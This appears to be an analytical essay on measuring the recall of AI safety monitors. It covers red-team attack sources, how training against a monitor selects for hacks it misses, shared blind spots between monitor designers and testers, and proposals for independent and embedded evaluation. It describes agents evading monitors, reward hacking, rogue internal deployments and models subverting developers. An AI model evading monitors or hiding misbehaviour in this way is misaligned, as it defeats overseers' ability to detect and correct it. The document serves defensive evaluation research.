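The miss rates mentioned earlier come from a November 2026 study by Griffin and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute. For the same monitor and tasks, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 23.0% depending on how they produced the attacks. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0% to 1.2% for the lowest rate and 10.8% to 36.8% for the highest, but they do not overlap.

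An attacker with direct access to the real monitor might exceed the highest figure, because the team developed all its attacks against stand-in monitors and used the real one only for the final measurement. On the other hand, some of the attacks depended heavily on the setting. One method had a miss rate of 20.8% in the setting where the team developed it, but never got above 0.7% in a second setting.

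A developer who wants a single number from results like these could argue for the highest miss rate. If the test attacks are harder to catch than real ones, the real miss rate should be lower, even if the test attacks are unrealistic or come in the wrong proportions. Evaluators call such a test conservative.

Carlini and colleagues give a version of this argument that applies even without an adversary. Suppose a system fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing this, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A determined adversary might find the failure, and if a powerful adversary tries hard and can't, that is strong evidence that the system won't fail by accident either.

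The argument can be made exact. Suppose that A(K, B) includes every way in which the agent might misbehave in deployment, and the evaluator knows the worst-case miss rate over A(K, B). Deployed misbehaviour is then some mixture of these possibilities, and the average of a mixture can't be higher than its highest component. So

miss rate in deployment ≤ worst-case miss rate

whatever the mixture is. If the worst case is 2%, the developer doesn't need to know how common each kind of attack will be, which removes one of the most difficult problems in testing a monitor. This would be a very good reason to prefer harsh tests if the evaluator could establish both assumptions.

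Neither is easy to establish. The evaluator may not have thought of everything the agent might do. And since no search is complete, the evaluator knows only the highest miss rate that the red team found. If the red team reached a miss rate of 2% and a better one would have reached 30%, the real miss rate could be 10%.

### What the Institute objects to

The Institute's team has two objections to relying on conservative tests. First, people can dismiss a bad result as unrealistic, and a test that can only reassure the developer isn't much use. The more time, information and freedom the red team has, the easier it is to say that no deployed agent would behave like that. Suppose a harsh test finds that a monitor misses 23% of attacks. A developer who already planned to deploy the monitor can point out that the attackers spent weeks on the problem, and deploy it anyway.

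A developer could partly avoid this by deciding beforehand what the red team may do and what miss rate would be too high. That would make it harder to reject the attackers' methods after seeing the result. This is one purpose of a threat model, and the image researchers insisted that attackers keep to the limits each defence's developers had stated. However, agreeing on rules doesn't make the attacks realistic, so a developer who follows the rules may still reject a monitor that would have worked well.

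The second objection is that a good result doesn't show that the test was harsh enough. Griffin and colleagues had limited success for several weeks before they found three ways past the monitor. If they had stopped early, or had used only the two prompts they had from previous work, they would have reported a miss rate of at most 0.5%. The thirteen image defences also support this objection, since most of their developers had seriously tried to break them.

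The choice of attackers matters too. On selected scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' study, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while over 500 competition participants collectively succeeded every time. An evaluator with only the automated search could not have known how much it missed.

A red team's effort also doesn't necessarily make a test harsher in every respect, because the team may not notice artefacts that make its attacks easier to catch. The team can also miss failures that no adversary designed. In the incident mentioned earlier, an agent's mistaken reasoning misled a monitor, and the monitoring system flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, compared with about 50% once Anthropic removed the reasoning.

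The second objection seems more serious than the first. A developer can agree in advance to take bad results seriously, but can't guarantee that the red team will find the best attack. Doubling the red team's budget provides some evidence about whether it has, and so does asking it to find a weakness deliberately planted in a copy of the monitor. If the red team misses the planted weakness, its failure to beat the real monitor means little. Even if it finds that weakness, it might still overlook a different kind.

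Leaving failed attacks out of the count, as Griffin and colleagues do in their main measure, can also make a test look harsher than it is. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts that all succeed and the monitor misses 10, a miss rate of 10%. If the red team deliberately made 50 of the 90 flagged attempts fail, the miss rate would double to 20%, although no more attacks got through. Counting flagged failures as catches keeps the rate at 10%. In their data, counting this way lowered one miss rate from 20.8% to 17.5%, a fairly small effect.

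### Legitimacy arguments

A legitimacy argument is a case for applying test results to deployment. The most common one is that the test was conservative. A developer could instead argue that the test attacks are typical of what the agent would do, but would then have to address whether the attacks are realistic and whether each kind appears in the right proportion.

A conservative argument for an imaginary monitor might go as follows. The developer expects harm to come mainly from an agent that skips security checks to finish its work faster. The red team, which unlike the agent knew the monitor's full instructions, spent three months on attacks that skip checks. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks levelled off at 4% after the first month. The red team also found all five weaknesses that colleagues had planted in copies of the monitor. The developer concludes that the monitor will probably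 miss no more than 4% of skipped checks in deployment.

A critic could now question each step. For example, the agent might have learned about the monitor from its training data, or the five planted weaknesses might have been too easy. The argument also doesn't cover data theft. Writing the argument down lets other people find its weakest assumption, which they can't do with only the 4% figure, but the argument could still be wrong.

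When different attacks give very different results, the developer also has to explain why some should count more than others. To conclude that the OpenAI monitor's real miss rate is closer to 0.5% than to 23%, someone would have to argue that simple prompted attacks resemble real misbehaviour more than the other attacks do. When the range of results is narrow, the developer still has to explain why an untried method wouldn't have widened it. Griffin and colleagues don't offer a convincing argument of either kind for their own results.

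### Who adapts

The source of the misbehaviour determines whether a monitor should be judged by its worst case. A person attacking a company's agents can learn about the monitor, try different attacks and keep the ones that work. A model trying to evade the monitor could do the same. Against these adversaries, a monitor's average performance on a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how well it will do.

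Exploits that a model learns in training need not be adapted to the monitor, because training strengthens whatever earns reward. If a hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it, training does not favour hacks that the monitor misses. They may still be hard to detect, but only by coincidence. A harsh test could then greatly overestimate the miss rate, and a test on a realistic mix of hacks would be more informative.

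This changes if the monitor affects the reward. Suppose a model uses two kinds of hack equally often, and the monitor catches 90% of one kind and 20% of the other. Overall recall is 55%. Now suppose a hack earns 1 point if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor flags it, and each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its average reward, before rescaling the shares to add up to 100%:

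| Round | Easy to catch | Hard to catch | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 11% | 89% | 28% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 21% |

The monitor hasn't changed, and neither has its recall on either kind of hack. If the developer had left the monitor out of the reward, both kinds would have earned 1 point every time, and overall recall would have stayed at 55%.

Real training is more complicated because a model can also invent new hacks and change how it writes about them. Griffin and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended on both completing a harmful task and avoiding a stand-in monitor. The real monitor's miss rate rose from 0.5% to 5.1% after the first 5,500 runs and to 20.8% after about 22,000, even though the model never received feedback from that monitor. The speed may not be typical of ordinary training, since this was one successful training run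 after several failures and the team was deliberately rewarding harm. Still, a developer who uses one monitor in training and saves another for deployment can't assume that the second is unaffected, especially if the two are similar.

Developers can create the same pressure without putting the monitor's score into the reward. If they delete flagged runs and train on the rest, the only hacks the model learns from are those the monitor missed. Choosing the version of a model with the fewest flags has a similar but weaker effect, because that version may misbehave less or may just be harder to catch. In both cases, recall measured before the selection is likely to overstate the monitor's recall afterwards.

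## Independence between those who build the monitor and those who test it

If the people who design a monitor also write the attacks used to test it, they may overlook the same behaviours in both. The test can then unintentionally favour attacks the monitor catches, even though training and model selection can push an agent towards whatever the monitor misses.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose a monitor's designers never imagined a fifth of the attacks that will occur in deployment. The monitor misses all of those and catches everything else. The designers' generator has the same blind spot, so it proposes such attacks only 4% of the time:

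| | Imagined attacks | Unimagined attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the monitor flags | 100% | 0% | |
| Share of the test set | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Share in deployment | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The measured miss rate is 4%, but the true rate is 20%. With 1,000 test attacks, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the developer would be fairly confident that recall is between 95% and 97%. A larger test would narrow that range but would not correct the estimate.

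The testers can fix this even if they overlook as many attacks as the designers do, as long as what they overlook is unrelated to what the monitor misses. A fifth of their attacks will then get past the monitor, and measured recall will be 80%.

The developer might also find the blind spot by reading the 40 missed attacks. If they all work in the same way, the developer learns more about the monitor from that than from the 96% figure, but still doesn't know how common such attacks will be.

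### What independence can mean

The most obvious kind of independence is having different people write the attacks, but they may use the same language model to write them, and that model may also be the monitor. They may also have the same information. Testers who have read the monitor's instructions know what its designers worried about, and may end up worrying about the same things.

A team that wants to deploy its monitor next week also has an incentive to stop looking for failures once the recall figure is good enough. Outside evaluators have incentives too, since they may want the company to invite them back. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which tests other companies' monitors, also makes its own, called Watcher. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) discloses that the organisation will apply lessons from these tests to Watcher. This doesn't necessarily bias the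 tests, but readers should know about it.

Finally, even honest work by independent testers can give the public a misleading picture if the company chooses which results to publish. For example, five teams might measure a monitor's recall as 95%, 92%, 88%, 80% and 65%, and the company might release only the first two results.

A test can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. A separate team within the company has different people but the same employer. A rival company has very different incentives but may use similar methods. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic compared notes because no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests. The exchange covered models' behaviour rather than monitors' recall, but two companies could swap attack generators in the same way.

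### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Even people who work completely separately can make the same mistakes. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, a method of making software more reliable. Several programmers independently write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together.

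*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

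Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 that would be expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together 704 times, when fewer than one such case would be expected across the million inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

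A shared education doesn't explain this well, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. About half of the 45 faults affected more than one version. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other versions.

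Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult. Another possibility is that programmers make many unique mistakes but catch most of them in testing, so the common misconceptions remain. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, a later study of the same versions, found that programmers had made equivalent errors in some cases.

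The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's proponents attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

### Why separate teams overlook the same attacks

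The idea that some things are harder for everyone is easy to apply to attacks. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen team overlooks a particular kind of attack. For two teams that work separately,

chance that both overlook it = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

If some attacks are easier to overlook than others, the two teams will overlook the same attacks more often than they would by chance, even if they have never met. Their omissions are independent only if all attacks are equally easy to overlook.

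Suppose 80% of real attacks are of kinds that only 5% of teams overlook, and the other 20% are of kinds that 80% of teams overlook. The average team overlooks 20% of attacks. If teams' omissions were independent, two teams would both overlook 4% of attacks, but here they both overlook 13%.

Suppose one team builds a monitor that misses whatever attacks the team overlooked, and a second team tests it on every attack it can think of, in realistic proportions. The monitor's true recall averages 80%, but the test gives an estimate of about 91%. This is closer than the 96% estimate from the generator with the same blind spot as the monitor, but still far too high. Pooling attacks from two outside teams lowers the estimate to about 89%, and it takes ten teams to lower it to 81%.

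### Similar mistakes by language models

N-version programming used to be expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made code cheap enough that people are experimenting with many versions again. The same drop in cost lets a developer generate attacks with several models instead of one. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

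Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models agree doesn't work, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right. Goel and colleagues started from an existing measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

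If two monitors each classify 90% of transcripts correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of transcripts and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, their similarity is (94 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7% of transcripts rather than 1%, so the second monitor correctly classifies only 30% of the transcripts that the first gets wrong.

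Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they give the same wrong answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Using a second company's model therefore provides less independence than one might hope, and perhaps less with each new generation of models.

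In the same study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84). Some of this is because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

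The study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and did not test models on reading agents' transcripts for sabotage. The models are from early 2025 or before, and the results are correlations. So the study doesn't show how often a monitor and a generator from different companies share a blind spot, though it is a good reason to check.

One place to check is quality control, where developers often have a language model throw out test attacks that don't look harmful. Suppose a generator produces the unimagined attacks in the right proportion, 20%, but the language model shares the monitor's blind spot and rejects five out of six of them as harmless. They then make up only 4% of the remaining test set, and measured recall is back to 96%. The developer could catch this by having people read a random sample of the rejected attacks.

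### Outsiders without access and insiders with it

An outsider may write weak attacks if they don't know which tools a company's agents have, what ordinary work looks like there, or which parts of a transcript the monitor reads. They probably also have to practise on a stand-in for the real system. If their attacks are weak, the monitor catches them and its recall looks higher than it is.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case against testing from outside. Companies have often given outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught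 some recent incidents because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

An insider has none of these problems, but has probably sat in the meetings where the designers decided which attacks to worry about. Those discussions make it hard to think of attacks nobody mentioned. The insider may write excellent attacks of the expected kinds and none of the others, in which case the test would measure recall accurately on the expected kinds but give a wrong estimate of overall recall.

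A developer can have the same outsiders write attacks first without and then with inside information about the monitor. This is better than choosing one condition by asking which bias is larger. For the first set, the outsiders know only what the agents do and what harm the company fears. Once they have handed it in, they get the monitor's instructions, its past verdicts and a chance to question its designers, and they write a second set. Comparing recall on the two sets shows how much the access helped. The set without access has to come first because people can't forget the designers' assumptions once they have heard them.

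This takes longer than a single round, and the outsiders may still resemble the insiders in other ways. Researchers who specialise in AI monitoring read the same papers and practise on the same public benchmarks. Someone who investigates fraud or industrial sabotage might know less about language models but think of attacks that none of those researchers would.

### Sealed tests, several generators and advance registration

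A sealed test set is one that someone other than the developer writes and keeps secret. The developer hands over a finished monitor with its threshold set and gets back a recall figure without seeing the attacks. This prevents the developer from tuning the monitor to the test, whether on purpose or not.

A sealed test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a monitor, all with a true recall of 80%, to a sealed test of 200 attacks. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will score about 85% by luck. Similar versions tend to miss the same attacks, which makes the effect smaller. The keeper of the test can limit the number of submissions, or save some attacks for a single final run. A sealed test can still omit kinds of attack that whoever wrote it didn't think of.

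Using several unrelated generators deals with that problem better. They should differ in more than the model that writes the text. For example, some attacks could be written by people, some made by editing real transcripts, and some produced by runs in a working test environment. Apollo Research used three sources when it tested auto mode, a feature in which an Anthropic monitor decides whether a coding agent may take its next action. The sources were failures inserted into real coding sessions, existing benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, and attacks generated during the test. This variety is useful, although one organisation still chose all three sources.

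A developer who has results from several generators can report recall separately for each, as when leaving out one generator at a time. If recall varies widely, at least some of the generators are a poor guide to deployment. Similar recall across generators is harder to interpret, because they could all fail to produce the attacks that the monitor misses.

Registering a test in advance means filing a dated plan before anyone sees the results. The plan would state the monitor's version and threshold, who will write the attacks and what information they will have, which attempts will count, how many attacks there will be, and what recall would be too low. It should also commit the company to publishing the result, whatever it is. If the company with five teams had registered all five tests, outsiders would at least know that three results were missing.

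A test plan can't specify every attack in advance, because good attackers change their approach as they learn. But it can set the rules for stopping, so that testers don't stop just because they like the result. The testers could also use the exploratory phase only to develop attacks, then measure the monitor's recall on new attacks.

### What companies publish

Companies mostly test their own monitors and publish parts of the results. GovAI reviewed the public information about offline monitoring and knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had released any. It concluded that outsiders could not tell from this information how effective either company's monitoring was.

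Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. In the blind-spot example, if employees never noticed the unimagined attacks, the monitor's recall would look like 100% when it is 80%. The employees and the monitor worked separately, as the students had, but they could still miss the same attacks.

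GovAI recommends that companies report four figures:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
3. the share of those that the reviewers then escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures are uninformative. This is by far the hardest of the five to follow, because nobody yet knows how to show that synthetic attacks are similar enough. The other four are mostly record-keeping. A company could follow all five and still write every attack itself, so the recommendations would make self-testing more transparent but not independent.

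Companies have published more since. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a November blog post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 and documents from Anthropic and OpenAI for results on synthetic attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, describes several layers of monitoring, from probes to human responders. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. This mix is much better than a comparison with staff reports, because an audit of real traffic can reveal things that the people who wrote the simulated attacks never considered.

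### Claims for outsiders to check

An evaluator can ask a company to commit to a claim, rather than provide more figures, and then try to refute that claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach, borrowing from independent auditing in other industries. One claim in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is that the developer would detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers.

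monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the approach to monitors. They propose six claims, beginning with these:

- Coverage: monitors run in all of the company's internal deployments.
- Capability: if a rogue internal deployment occurred, meaning roughly that an AI was running inside the company outside its control, the monitors would detect it.
- Trust: the company can trust the monitors themselves.

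They focus on whether someone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident properly, and they leave out sandboxes and other ways of containing an agent.

A recall figure is evidence only for the capability claim, and it still needs a legitimacy argument to connect the test attacks to a real rogue deployment. The trust claim also raises a problem of independence, this time between the monitor and the agent it watches. As monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, companies often build monitors from their own internal models. If a training flaw affected both the agent and the monitor, the monitor might overlook the agent's misbehaviour or even assist it, and a test using another model's attacks might not reveal this.

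Claims like these give an outsider more freedom than a request for figures does, because the outsider decides how to look for a counterexample. But failing to find one is convincing only if the outsider had enough access and time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently obtained much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot run in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies had to approve the release of non-public information, which could have let them hide bad news. METR therefore stated that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

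METR (2026) used another safeguard when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see what METR had thought before Anthropic revised the report.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators examine the monitoring of internal agents, among other things. It also recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. Apollo warned in its *Principles* that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings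 have little influence on the companies' decisions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) describes a first step in this direction at OpenAI. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, under rules limiting their access. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

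That last right matters a great deal for recall figures, because a reader can't interpret a recall of 90% without knowing roughly how the testers made the attacks, what they knew about the monitor and which threshold it used. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of a successful attack would help other attackers. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist of context to report, covering the auditor's identity, the scope and method of the evaluation, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process and any review of the results. An evaluator could usually fill this in without revealing how any attack works. If a redaction removed one of these items, the evaluator could at least report that it was missing.

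The timing of publication also matters, because monitors change quickly. If a company asks an evaluator to wait three months and replaces the monitor before then, the published recall will describe a monitor no longer in use. The company could fairly ask for time to fix a weakness first, but the evaluator would then need to report both the original figure and the new one, as METR did with its two reviews.

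Embedded evaluators may also become less independent the longer they stay. After months of working with a monitor's designers, they will know the system well enough to attack it properly, but they may have come to share the designers' view of which attacks are plausible. GovAI's preference for continuous assessment makes this more likely. Regularly replacing some evaluators would help, as would having a second, outside group write attacks without meeting the designers.
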